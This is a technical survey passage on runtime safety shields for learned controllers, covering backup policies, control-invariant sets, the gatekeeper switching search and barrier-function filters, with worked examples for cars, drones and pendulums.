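Let ε = 1, and let the cart pass p = 0 at v = 1.1. For the nearest resting state, e = 0, the left side is 1.21, so the cart is outside that state's level set. For e = 0.55 the left side is 0.91, so the cart is inside the level set around that state. The regulator can bring a moving cart to rest more easily a short way ahead than at its current position.

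Even if the current state lies in the nearest level set, the controller may choose a different resting state at the next step, and the proof does not show that the cart's state lies in the new level set. The theorem's conclusion may still hold for the cart-pole, and the experiment recorded no violations.

The mistake could cause a crash if the designer stores only a short list of resting states. A drone near a thin wall may be in the level set of a hover point on its own side, while the closest hover point on the list is on the other side. The regulator for that closest point would then steer the drone into the wall.

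The argument holds if the backup policy records which resting state's level set a backup run enters, and keeps using that state's regulator until the task policy takes over again. The level set is invariant under that regulator, so the machine stays in it. The record becomes part of the backup policy's state, like the timer in the earlier example of the car and the lay-by. The shield must also look for any resting state whose level set contains the predicted state, instead of testing only the nearest. For the cart-pole, this means minimising a quadratic function of one variable.

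A controller without memory can also work if it chooses the resting state with the smallest ratio V/ε instead of the nearest one. The regulator for that state cannot increase the ratio, and switching to another resting state can only lower it, so the machine never leaves the union.

### Polytopes for linear systems

For a linear model with linear constraints, the designer can compute the exact set of states from which a given control law keeps the system within its limits forever. The designer starts with all states that satisfy the state and input limits under that law, removes every state whose successor lies outside the set, and repeats the removal on the smaller set until no more states are removed. Each round adds linear inequalities, so the result is a *polytope*, a region with flat faces. For u = −0.7x in the example, the limits leave |x| ≤ 0.714, and the first round removes nothing,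 so this interval is the final set.

The same procedure can search for the largest control invariant set if it removes only states from which no admissible input leads back into the set. In the example, the set's boundary moves from 3 to 2.92, then 2.85, and so on towards 2.5, which it never reaches. Stopping early therefore gives a set that is not invariant. After ten rounds, for instance, the boundary is at 2.58, and the system escapes from there whatever the motor does.

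Working outwards avoids this problem. Yun and colleagues define the recoverable states by starting with a certified set and repeatedly adding the safe states from which some input leads into the current set. In the example, the boundary moves from 0.714 to 1.01, 1.26, 1.47, 1.64 and 1.78. Each of these sets is control invariant, so the designer can stop after any step.

Polytopes fit tightly against flat constraints, including in the corners that ellipsoids leave empty. A ball that just fits inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.25% in ten. For a linear system, the PSF's optimisation remains a quadratic program if the terminal set is a polytope, while an ellipsoid adds a quadratic constraint. But the number of faces of a polytope can grow quickly with the number of variables, while an ellipsoid needs only one matrix.

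Both shapes are convex, so they leave out part of a safe region that bends or branches. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) says designers accept this because convex sets are simple to describe and compute with, and because every unsafe point has exactly one closest safe point.

### Computing the whole safe set in advance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* approximates the largest control invariant set directly. It covers the state space with a grid and assigns each point its current margin to the nearest violation. It then repeatedly lowers each value to the best margin that any control can maintain from that point, until the values converge. The points with a non-negative margin approximate the set. If the designer uses the largest control invariant set as the terminal safe set, the backup policy can't safely reach it from any state outside, so the shield only has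 to check that the next state lies in the set.

The method suits systems with few variables and fixed surroundings whose tasks require operating close to the limits of what is possible. It is also a good benchmark for other methods, and Yun and colleagues used it that way. For larger systems, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) recommends leaving the safe set implicit, as the set of states for which the filter finds a plan. This avoids having to compute or store the set in advance.

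Some control loops run too fast for online planning, so Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) plan offline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*. They use a model predictive controller to compute a *feasible state-action set*, which contains every state-input pair that keeps the machine able to satisfy its constraints. At runtime, the shield replaces any action outside this set with the closest one inside it.

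For the example system, the ideal feasible set contains all pairs (x, u) with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |1.2x + u| ≤ 2.5. At x = 2 it allows inputs from −0.5 to 0.1, and at x = 2.45 only inputs from −0.5 to −0.44. The shield can apply these limits without running a simulation.

An offline plan needs a terminal condition, as an online one does. If the planner checked only that |x| stays within 3 for ten steps, it would accept x = 2.58, the same false boundary as before. Schäfer and colleagues count states beyond the "point of no return" as unsafe, so a ten-step check alone would not meet their definition. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) had already used this property in training, by returning the simulated system to its previous state whenever it left the invariant set, instead of continuing a run that was bound to fail.

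Storing inputs as well as states makes the table larger. At 100 grid points per variable, a table for two state variables and one input has a million entries. Schäfer and colleagues tested their method on a nonlinear laboratory machine with one degree of freedom, where the agent explored successfully and its policy converged. This is evidence that the method works on small physical machines, but it doesn't show that it scales to larger ones.

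### Sets estimated from data

All these constructions need a model of the dynamics. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, instead use recorded transitions (state, action, next state). They look for a *probabilistic controlled invariant set*. From every state in it, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now a permitted risk.

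The method assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on a known list of features of the state and action. For each state and action, regression on the data then gives a cautious lower estimate of the probability of remaining in a candidate set. The algorithm starts with the whole constraint set, removes the states whose estimate is below 1 − ε, and repeats the removal until the set stops shrinking.

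States may remain in the set by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidate states each have a 5% chance of failing a test, and the designer tests each one 20 times. About 360 will pass every test, although they are no safer than the rest. All 360 would pass again if the designer reused the same data, but about two thirds would fail at least once in 20 new tests.

Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to grow the set and another to certify it. The certification data come from separate runs that have their own random numbers and use a policy that does not depend on the learner. The algorithm evaluates the finished candidate set once on these data and accepts it only if every state passes. A later candidate needs new certification data, because repeated tests on the same data would bring back the selection problem.

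This separation makes the estimate trustworthy, but the permitted risk still adds up across blocks of N steps, as it did for the camera-based safety filters. The method also needs an initial safe set to protect the machine while it gathers data. This could be a level set around a regulator, which the method would then enlarge using the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Without the shield, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations. With it, all 30 were, for both learning algorithms they tried. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other, probably because the shield sometimes kept the car from building the momentum it needed. The experiment used a hand-tuned confidence margin,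 so it does not test the formal guarantee. The method used a grid of 200 by 30 points for two state variables, so it scales as poorly as other grid methods.

### Reversibility when no safe set is known

Sometimes no one can specify the set of safe states explicitly. For example, a simulator may show that a robot has tipped over on rough ground without providing a formula for when it will tip. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* handles this case by checking whether the robot could undo the proposed action.

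The method assumes that failure is permanent, so no sequence of actions leads out of an unsafe state. Suppose the current state x is known to be safe and the proposed action leads to x′. If the planner finds a way back from x′ to x in the simulator, then x′ is neither a failure nor a state from which failure is unavoidable. The shield repeats this check at each step, building a chain of return paths to the starting state.

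A path that returns the robot exactly from x′ to x removes the need to know a terminal safe set in advance. The robot could go from x to x′ and back forever, so the states on this loop form a control invariant set.

The planner samples action sequences and rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the method accepts any state within a tolerance δ of the original one. Because the loop no longer closes exactly, the guarantee is lost. If δ is too large, the planner could even count a failed state near the original one as a successful return. If δ is too small, the planner misses ways back that exist.

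An experiment with a simulated robot among fifteen obstacles measured this trade-off by comparing the method's decisions with the true constraints over 300,000 short random runs. With δ = 0.075, the method wrongly rejected 264,064 actions, at an average distance of 0.302 from the nearest constraint. Doubling δ reduced the wrong rejections to 27,974 and the average distance to 0.081. The method approved no unsafe actions at either setting.

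During training on a cart-pole, the policy with the reversibility shield earned an average reward of 534, compared with 538 for a policy whose shield knew the true constraints. Neither violated a constraint, while an unshielded policy violated one in 77% of episodes. In a navigation task around a sinkhole, the policy with the reversibility shield earned 843 and the one whose shield knew the constraints earned 782. The unshielded policy earned 959 but violated a constraint in 4.6% of episodes.

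A successful return rules out failure along the way only if failures are permanent, as with a sinkhole or a broken arm. A car can exceed a speed limit and slow down again, so its return does not show that it obeyed the limit. Requiring reversibility can also be far too strict. If the state includes battery charge and the robot cannot recharge, no action is exactly reversible, and the shield would block even a short drive across an empty room.

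## Designing or training the backup policy

A backup policy that can recover from more states lets the task policy move farther beyond a small terminal safe set. The designer can write the backup policy by hand or train it.

### Only the terminal controller needs a proof

Bastani builds the backup policy from a terminal controller, which keeps the machine inside the terminal safe set, and a *recovery policy*, which is meant to bring the machine into the set from elsewhere. The terminal controller needs a proof of safety because it may have to run forever, longer than any simulation. The recovery policy runs for at most N steps, and the shield simulates those steps before using them. The recovery policy can therefore be anything that returns an action, including an unverified neural network.

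For the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the previous section, a bad recovery policy reduces the range of states from which the system can recover. The motor limit is again 0.5, and the terminal safe set is |x| ≤ 0.714, inside which the control is u = −0.7x. The table gives the largest |x| from which each recovery policy succeeds.

| Recovery policy outside the terminal safe set | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
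| Full push towards zero | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| Gentle push, u = −0.25x | 0.92 | 1.19 |
| Full push away from zero | 0.714 | 0.714 |

The recovery policy in the last row drives the system towards the limit it is supposed to avoid, yet the shield remains safe. No simulated run that starts outside the terminal safe set reaches it, so the shield rejects every action that would leave the set, and the recovery policy never acts. This confines the task policy to 29% of the largest control invariant set, compared with 88% when the recovery policy makes ten full pushes towards zero.

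The last row does not meet Kim and colleagues' definition of a backup policy, which requires the policy to keep the system inside the terminal safe set and to recover from every state in some neighbourhood of it. Invariance of the set is enough for safety, but recovery from the neighbourhood lets the task policy go some way outside the set.

These methods assume that the model is accurate, and training can make model errors more dangerous. If the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, a recovery policy may learn to swerve at speeds that make the real car skid. The shield uses the same tyre model, so it approves the swerve. Fast recovery also tends to use the brakes or motors at their limits, which leaves little spare capacity to correct an error.

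In an apparent counterexample, Yun and colleagues tested MPS with a trained recovery policy on their lane-keeping task, and the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of 10,000 episodes, once by 0.67 m. They suspect that rapid switching between the task policy and the backup was the cause. But the induction holds for any amount of switching, so one of its assumptions must have failed. It may have been the assumption that the backup can recover from the starting state. Their own method accepted a starting state only if its backup policy could recover from it. MPS used the same sampler but had a separately trained recovery policy, which may have been unable to recover from some of those states.

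### Manoeuvres, regulators and planners

Some machines have an obvious recovery manoeuvre, such as Bastani's example of a car slamming on its brakes. Such a manoeuvre needs no training and almost no computation, and an engineer can predict what it will do.

A backup policy can also have several stages. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) describes backups that follow a manoeuvre for a fixed time, then blend over a short interval into a second controller, which they keep using. For example, a car could change lanes and then settle into steady driving. The shield has to record when the manoeuvre began, because the backup's action depends on how much time has passed since then.

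A designer who has computed a terminal safe set usually already has a linear regulator and can also use it for recovery. Outside the certified region, the regulator's commands may exceed the motors' limits, so the designer has to clip them. The proof no longer applies there, but the simulation shows whether the regulator still works. The regulator minimises a sum of penalties on deviation and effort instead of the time to reach the safe set. Like the gentle push in the table, it may move the system in the right direction but not arrive within the allowed number of steps.

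Yun and colleagues used a clipped regulator of this kind as the hand-designed recovery policy for the lane-keeping vehicle. They wrote a more elaborate policy for their quadrotor. Its outer loop calculates an acceleration that would slow the drone and bring it towards hovering height, with extra caution near the ceiling. The inner loop then tilts the drone to produce that acceleration.

A planner computes a new manoeuvre for each situation, as in a predictive safety filter or *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding* (2024), but this takes computation time and the solver can fail, as described earlier. Training a recovery policy does most of the computation before the machine runs, so at runtime the shield only has to evaluate a network at each simulated step.

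Learned backups are fairly new in filters that use barrier functions to correct actions continuously. *SAFTER* (2026) traces the backup version of these filters to 2018, when the backup controller was fixed in advance, and lists learned backups from 2025 and 2026. Bastani had already trained a backup policy for MPS in 2019.

### Practising where the task policy goes

A recovery policy is only useful in states that the task policy actually reaches. Bastani therefore generates the starting states for training as follows.

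1. Draw a starting state for the task and a random number of steps between 0 and N.
2. Run the task policy for that many steps.
3. If the resulting state breaks a constraint, discard it and draw again. Otherwise, start a recovery run from there.

For the cart-pole, the recovery policy trains on the speeds and tilts that occur while the cart is travelling to the right. If the task policy later starts reaching different states, the recovery policy may do poorly in them, and the shield will then intervene more often. The shield remains safe, but the recovery policy may need retraining.

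The simplest training objective in Bastani's paper gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in the terminal safe set. This encourages the backup policy to arrive early but doesn't penalize it for passing through unsafe states on the way. In the cart-pole task, for example, the policy could let the pole tip past its permitted angle, bring it back and still earn the full reward for the remaining steps, even though the shield would reject that run.

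The reward also changes abruptly at the edge of the set and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Bastani trained the cart-pole policies by following gradients through the simulated dynamics, which cannot improve a policy when the reward is flat. The paper's alternative is to penalise the squared distance to the nearest safe resting state. This gives a useful gradient, but the designer has to choose how to weight tilt against cart speed.

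### The safe-arrival value

PS2-RL, a 2026 method by Yun and colleagues, first trains a recovery policy with an objective that gives credit only for arriving safely, and more credit for arriving sooner. It then trains a task policy with the resulting filter in place.

Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the states of a run that starts at x with action u and then follows the recovery policy. Let b(x) be 1 if x is in the terminal safe set and 0 otherwise. Let c(x) be 1 if x is outside the terminal safe set but breaks no constraint, and 0 otherwise. So c stays at 1 for as long as the outcome of the run is open. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the *safe-arrival value* of a run is

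Q(x, u) = Σₖ βᵏ · c(x₀) c(x₁) … c(xₖ₋₁) · b(xₖ),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, … and the product for k = 0 is 1.

Suppose the run reaches the terminal safe set after N steps without breaking a constraint. Every term before k = N is zero because b is zero. At k = N, b and all the factors c are 1, so the term is βᴺ. Every later term contains c(x_N), which is zero because x_N is in the terminal safe set. The sum is therefore βᴺ.

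If a run breaks a constraint before reaching the terminal safe set, b is 0 up to that moment, and the zero factor c makes every later term 0. The value is therefore 0 even if the machine reaches the set later. A run that stays safe forever but never reaches the set also gets 0, because b never becomes 1.

Yun and colleagues used β = 0.92 for the vehicle, which makes arrival worth 0.66 after 5 steps, 0.43 after 10 and 0.19 after 20. Even a very late safe arrival is worth more than a violation, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for violations.

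Speed matters because the shield allows only a fixed number of steps. Let d(x) be the fewest steps in which any admissible controller could safely bring the machine from x to the terminal safe set. The paper proves that the highest possible value at x is β^d(x). A policy that achieved this value everywhere would safely reach the terminal safe set from every state where any admissible controller could do so within the horizon.

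A real network has to trade off performance between starting states, so the network with the highest training objective can recover from fewer states within the horizon. Suppose the horizon is 20 steps and there are two starting states. One network reaches the terminal safe set in 5 steps from the first state and 25 from the second, while another takes 20 steps from each. With β = 0.92, the first network scores 0.66 + 0.12 = 0.78 and the second scores 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. Training would favor the first network, although only the second recovers from both states within the horizon.

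The value also satisfies a one-step equation,

Q(x, u) = b(x) + β c(x) Q(x′, π(x′)),

where x′ is the next state and π is the recovery policy. The value of an undecided state is β times the value of the next one, so credit for an arrival spreads backwards along the run. Most reinforcement learning algorithms already learn from equations of this form. Yun and colleagues used a variant of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

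Learning from this objective is hard at first because an untrained network almost never reaches the terminal safe set from a distant starting state. Nearly every run therefore scores 0, which provides no information about how to improve. Yun and colleagues began with states close to steady driving and slightly enlarged the region of starting states whenever more than 90% of the last 50 runs reached the set safely, until the region covered the whole range. They describe this curriculum as a training aid that the method does not strictly require.

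### How much the trained policies recovered

The lane-keeping vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre and head within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. It could accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and its backup policy had one second to reach a small region around steady driving at 5 m/s. Yun and colleagues tested both recovery policies from about 4.9 million grid points, with speeds from 0 to 12 m/s. Of the states outside the terminal safe set, the clipped regulator recovered 23% and the trained policy recovered 33%.

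Even a perfect policy would score well below 1 on this measure. At 12 m/s, for instance, the vehicle needs more than a second of full braking to slow back down to about 5 m/s. Besides recovering new states, the trained policy could still recover 99.08% of the states that the regulator could.

The 98.18% coverage in the previous section comes from a separate test with a newly trained policy and a three-second horizon. Yun and colleagues raised β to 0.98 for this test because, at 0.92, arrival after the full 60 steps would have been worth less than 0.01, hardly distinguishable from failure. They measured coverage only at 5 m/s. This speed is probably favourable, because the vehicle is already at its required final speed and only has to correct its position and heading, so coverage at 12 m/s could be lower.

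The quadrotor had ten state variables, too many for a grid. It had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. Yun and colleagues recorded flights of a policy trained without any safety mechanism, perturbed the recorded states, and added artificial states just below the top of the loop. Each backup run then had two seconds to bring the quadrotor into a set of states close to hovering.

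| Starting states | Hand-designed recovery | Trained recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states away from the ceiling | 77.7% | 96.1% |
| Within 0.25 m of the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Below the top of the loop | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| All sampled states | 60% | 84% |

The last row also includes states close to the terminal safe set, all of which the trained policy recovered. The overall percentages depend on how many states the experimenters drew from each group. They don't show how close either policy is to optimal, because nobody knows how many of these states are recoverable by any controller.

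The gain was largest near the ceiling, where the task policy most needed room. The trained backup reduced the task policy's typical position error from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. The drone never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test flights with either backup. This is good evidence that a better recovery policy restores useful freedom to the task policy, at least in simulation with a known, deterministic model. The paper reports no hardware tests.

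Training the recovery policy on one graphics processor took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. When Yun and colleagues added two side walls, they had to train a new policy, which took 43 minutes.

### Several backups side by side

A car approaching a pillar might be able to pass it on either side and then stop. The designer can give the shield both manoeuvres instead of choosing one in advance. The shield simulates each and accepts the proposed action if at least one succeeds. It can then use any state in the union of the two recoverable sets.

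*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a union of control invariant sets is control invariant, because every state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and that set's controller can keep the machine inside it. In the pillar example, this holds as long as each manoeuvre ends in a terminal safe set and has a controller that can keep the machine there.

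The shield must also stick to a manoeuvre that it has checked. After accepting an action, it stores which backup succeeded, and if it rejects the next action, it uses that backup. The rest of the successful run is still valid, so the proof still holds. The shield may switch to the other backup only if a simulated run of that backup from the current state succeeds. Otherwise the car could begin to pass on the left, switch backups too late and hit the pillar.

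Averaging the two backups is dangerous for a similar reason. If one steers left around the pillar and the other steers right, their average drives straight into it. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* warns that naive mixing of manoeuvres can produce an unsafe input. It suggests changing manoeuvres only once the current one has ended and the second controller has taken over, which also avoids a sudden jump in the input. MPS allows such jumps, so it can change backups at any step where the new run passes the check.

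The problem is harder for a filter whose output must vary smoothly. Ong and colleagues impose a condition on the action for each safe set, and relax the conditions for all sets except the one in which the machine has the largest margin. Where two sets tie for the largest margin, neither condition can be relaxed, so a single action must satisfy both, a requirement they call *conjunctive compatibility*. In the pillar example, this requirement can fail where passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, because no single steering angle does both.

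The applications are spacecraft that must hold an orientation or a position. Because their actuators are weak, a single controller yields only a small certified region, and a filter built around that region keeps the spacecraft inside it. Combining several regions gives the spacecraft more room, but it can move between them only where they meet.

Each additional backup requires another simulation, although the simulations can run in parallel. A backup is worth adding if it recovers states that the others miss. In the lane-keeping experiment, running the regulator alongside the trained policy would have raised the fraction of states recovered only from 0.326 to about 0.328. A backup that steers around the other side of a pillar could add far more.

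### Training a new backup while old ones keep watch

Training in simulation, as in PS2-RL, puts no machine at risk. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2025) train a backup policy while the machine is operating. Their method, RLBUS, starts with one or more proven backup controllers, each with its own terminal safe set, and adds a neural network as a further backup.

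When the machine is inside a terminal safe set, the combined policy uses the proven controller for that set, not the network. In a thin band around each set, it blends smoothly from the network to that controller, and farther away it uses the network alone. The bands must not overlap, so it is always clear which proven controller should take over. This avoids the ambiguity between resting states that was a problem in the cart-pole proof.

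At first the network may be useless, so the shield relies on the older backups, and the machine explores only states from which they can recover it. As the network improves, its simulated runs begin to succeed from new states, and the shield lets the machine enter those states too. Rabiee and Safari prove that the machine stays safe however badly the network performs, provided the model is exact and the controller updates often enough.

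Collecting the training data takes almost no extra computation, because the shield already simulates runs under every backup. Runs that fail in simulation harm nobody and can still be used to train the network. RLBUS sets the reward for each run to its smallest safety margin, and one of the margins is how far inside a terminal safe set the run ends. The reward is negative if the run breaks a constraint or ends outside the set.

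Unlike the safe-arrival value, this reward distinguishes a near miss from a disaster, which helps an untrained network improve. But every step of a run receives the same reward, so a sensible action after a narrow escape gets the low reward that the escape caused. The reward also depends on the units and scaling of the margins, since metres from a wall and metres per second below a speed limit have to go on one scale. Yun and colleagues criticise earlier margin-based methods for this sensitivity and say that these methods needed a separate warm start to train stably.

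RLBUS averages its backups only in states where the combined safety margin is large enough. At the edge of that region, it switches to one backup whose own margin is sufficient and keeps using it until the machine returns to the edge. This works in continuous time because the machine must reach the edge before crossing it. With a shield that acts in discrete steps, the machine could cross the edge between steps, so the shield should check an averaged action just as it checks an action proposed by the task policy.

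The network must also stay the same while the machine depends on it. If the machine is in a state from which only the network can recover it, an update could leave the network unable to do so, and the earlier check would no longer be valid. RLBUS updates the network between episodes, when the simulated machine restarts from a new state. A real machine that cannot restart at will could keep the old network until the new one passes a check from the current state or the machine is back in a terminal safe set.

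Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with limits on its angle and speed. They provided two proven backups, one to hold it upright and one to hold it horizontal. The task policy earned the most reward at 0.8 radians from upright, a position from which neither backup could recover. After 100 episodes of training, the new backup's recoverable set included that position, and the task policy earned more than it did with the two original backups alone. Neither shielded version broke a constraint during training, while the unshielded policy did so repeatedly.

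The pendulum did not need a learned backup, however. Its motor could produce a torque of 1.5, while gravity never exerted more than 1, so the motor could hold the pendulum still at any angle. An engineer could have added a third regulator at 0.8 radians instead. The experiment shows that a backup can learn safely while other backups protect the system, but showing that learning finds recoveries an engineer would miss would require a machine that is harder to control. The quadrotor results of Yun and colleagues are stronger evidence that learning can find such recoveries, although their recovery policy learned entirely in simulation before any shield used it.

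## Deciding when to switch and how to correct an action

Two shields with the same backup policy, terminal safe set and horizon can leave the task policy very different amounts of freedom, because they intervene at different times and in different ways. MPS accepts an action only if the backup policy could take over one update later. A related method, gatekeeper, also checks later switching times. Backup control barrier functions and blended filters change the command gradually as the machine nears the edge of the recoverable set.

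### Switching later

Suppose a car may drive over a level crossing but must never stop on it. The crossing begins 12 m ahead and is 7 m long. The task policy drives at a steady 10 m/s, the backup policy brakes at 5 m/s², and the shield decides every half second.

| Time at 10 m/s before braking | Where the car stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m ahead | short of the crossing |
| 0.5 s | 15 m ahead | on the crossing |
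| 1 s | 20 m ahead | past the crossing |
| 1.5 s | 25 m ahead | past the crossing |
| 2 s | 30 m ahead | past the crossing |

MPS tests only the half-second delay. With that delay, the car would stop on the crossing, so MPS brakes at once and the car stops 2 m short. The car can then creep closer but never gets across, because its stopping point would have to move 7 m in half a second.

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, let the shield search for the switching time:

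1. Take the longest switching time on a grid. Simulate the task policy up to that time and the backup policy from then on.
2. If the simulated run breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal safe set, store it as the current plan and stop searching.
3. Otherwise try the next shorter switching time.
4. If no switching time works, keep the plan stored earlier.
5. Follow the stored plan until the next search.

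With a two-second search horizon, gatekeeper accepts the two-second delay on its first attempt, and the car drives over the crossing without slowing.

Half a second later the car is 7 m from the crossing, and braking now would stop it on the rails. Under MPS the car never enters such a state, because the MPS proof requires every state to be recoverable by the backup policy alone. With gatekeeper, the guarantee comes from the stored plan, which is safe forever and which the shield replaces only with another plan it has checked. If the next search fails or times out, the car must therefore follow the stored plan over the crossing. Braking after a timeout, which is safe in MPS, would be dangerous here.

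In Kim and colleagues' version, the shield applies the backup policy whenever a search finds no positive switching time. This is harmless if the task policy is deterministic and the model is exact, because the unused part of the last plan is still valid and the search finds it again. But a policy that explores at random, or that training has just updated, may choose different actions halfway to the crossing. The original rule of keeping the old plan covers that case, but it overrides the task policy's current choice with actions the policy planned earlier.

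MPS needs only the action that the task policy currently proposes, whereas gatekeeper has to predict the policy's actions over the whole search horizon. This difference matters for learned controllers because gatekeeper has to evaluate the policy at every simulated step, which can take a lot of computation if the policy is a large neural network.

The search takes little computation because it varies only one number. Agrawal and colleagues used ten grid points and measured a median search time of 3.4 ms. The simulations don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

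Switching from the task policy to the backup as late as possible isn't always best. A car that swerves at the last moment may end up farther from its intended path than one that swerves gently a little earlier. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, therefore let the designer choose the switching time that minimises any suitable measure of deviation from the task policy's plan. The deviation is zero until the switch, so the total afterwards is an upper bound on how much better the best possible safe plan could have been, and the shield can calculate this bound as it runs.

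One simulation tested gatekeeper on three aircraft flying in formation among 24 forbidden zones. The aircraft could not stop or fly slower than 80% of their top speed, so their backup manoeuvre was to join the leader's path, which a planner had already checked. Gatekeeper needed 3.6 s of computation for the whole flight and kept every aircraft out of the zones. A nonlinear optimiser that repeatedly replanned the trajectory took 303 s and still let aircraft enter the zones. A filter with one barrier function per zone also let aircraft enter them, but it had no backup manoeuvre, so its failure is not evidence against the backup CBF described below.

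### What a test of the backup leaves out

Kim and colleagues (April 2026) call the problem at the crossing "safety evaluation on backup". The shield checks only whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed if it started almost immediately, not whether continuing under the task policy would be safe. A machine may have to continue under the task policy for a while before the backup becomes possible again.

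To compare filters, they look at each one's *filter-inactive set*, the states in which it leaves the task policy's command unchanged. Let Δt be the update interval and T_H gatekeeper's search horizon. Call a switching time T valid at a state if the machine can follow the task policy for time T and then the backup policy for the full backup horizon, without breaking a constraint, and end in the terminal safe set. Then:

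- MPS is inactive exactly where T = Δt is valid.
- Gatekeeper is inactive exactly where some T with 0 < T ≤ T_H is valid.

In any state where MPS is inactive, Δt is valid. If Δt ≤ T_H, gatekeeper's search includes Δt, so gatekeeper finds at least one valid positive time and is inactive too. The filter-inactive set of MPS is therefore contained in gatekeeper's. The converse is false, as the car at the crossing shows.

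The proof requires Δt to be on the search grid. If the grid had ten evenly spaced points over a ten-second horizon, the shortest stretch under the task policy would be one second, and the shield could reject an action that MPS, checking a tenth of a second ahead, would accept. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using multiples of Δt. They also warn that a short search horizon or a coarse grid can make gatekeeper behave almost exactly like MPS. The theorem compares the filters at the same state, so it doesn't prove that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole run, during which the two filters may lead the machine to different states.

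The criticism matters most when the backup policy is weak, because gatekeeper in effect uses the task policy as an extra recovery manoeuvre. If the recoverable set were as large as the largest control invariant set, MPS would reject only actions that lead to an unavoidable violation, and searching for a later switch could not help. At the crossing, MPS could also cross if its backup policy drove clear of the rails before braking.

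In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) enlarged the recoverable set of a simulated lane-keeping car by changing its backup policy. The first policy returned the car to steady driving. When they replaced it with one that stopped the car and steered more aggressively, the recoverable set became almost identical to the largest control invariant set computed on a grid. A good backup is harder to find for some machines than for others, but gatekeeper can compensate for a poor one as long as the task policy eventually brings the machine to a state from which the backup works. It would still reject a task policy that stayed safe forever but never brought the machine to a state from which the backup could reach the terminal safe set.

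### Correcting the command with a barrier function

MPS and gatekeeper pass the task policy's command unchanged until they switch. A car 21 m from a wall may accelerate freely at one decision and brake at full force at the next, then accelerate again as soon as the check succeeds. A *control barrier function* (CBF) makes the correction gradual. It is a measure of safety margin, h(x), which is zero or more exactly on the set the machine must not leave. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

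dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge the margin may shrink quickly. Near the edge it may shrink only slowly, and at the edge not at all.

It is hard to find an h for which such a command always exists. Distance to the wall does not work, because a car about to touch the wall at speed cannot stop in time. The backup CBF sets h to the smallest margin along a simulated run of the backup policy, including the margin by which the run ends inside the terminal safe set. This h is nonnegative exactly on the recoverable set.

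For a car at distance d from a wall and speed v, with full braking as the backup, the run ends d − v²/10 from the wall. So h = d − v²/10. If the car accelerates at a, this margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/5). With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

At h = 0, this permits only full braking.

Most machines have no such formula. The filter has to simulate the backup run, sample it at a series of future moments, and solve a quadratic program:

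| Part of the problem | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | minimise ‖u − u_task‖² |
| At each sampled moment | rate of change of the predicted margin ≥ −α(predicted margin) |
| At the end of the run | the same condition for the margin inside the terminal safe set |
| Input limits | u ∈ U |

This works when the input enters the dynamics linearly, which makes each condition linear in u. Chen and colleagues prove that the backup action is always a feasible solution to the program from a recoverable state. If the machine takes that action, it follows the run already simulated, so the predicted state at each fixed future moment stays the same. The margin's rate of change is therefore zero, which satisfies the condition. The designer must choose α so that the backup policy also meets the condition at the end of the run, inside the terminal safe set.

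To calculate the rates, the filter has to compute how a small change in the present state would alter every later point of the backup run. With n state variables, this takes n² differential equations on top of the n that describe the run. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a 16-variable quadrotor, which needs 272 equations, the simulation took about 5 ms and the quadratic program another 28 ms. The quadratic program is slow mainly because it has a separate constraint for each sampled moment.

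*Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints* (2023) argues that these constraints can also rule out many safe commands. Whether a state is recoverable depends only on the smallest margin, but the program limits how fast every margin may shrink. The paper replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, which keeps the number of constraints fixed no matter how finely the filter samples the run.

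The choice of α involves a trade-off. A small γ starts the correction early. A large γ gives the task policy more freedom but requires fast updates, because the condition holds only at the instant of the calculation. The car from the first section, 14.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s, has h = 2.65 m. With γ = 1 per second, the filter makes it brake at 3.8 m/s² or harder. With γ = 4 per second, the filter requires only about 0.2 m/s². If the car held that command for half a second, it would have 9.3 m left and need 11.9 m to stop. MPS avoids this problem because its simulation covers the whole interval until the next decision.

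### Mixing two commands

A *blended filter* avoids both the quadratic program and the n² extra equations. It simulates the backup run, finds the smallest margin h, and mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_task + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

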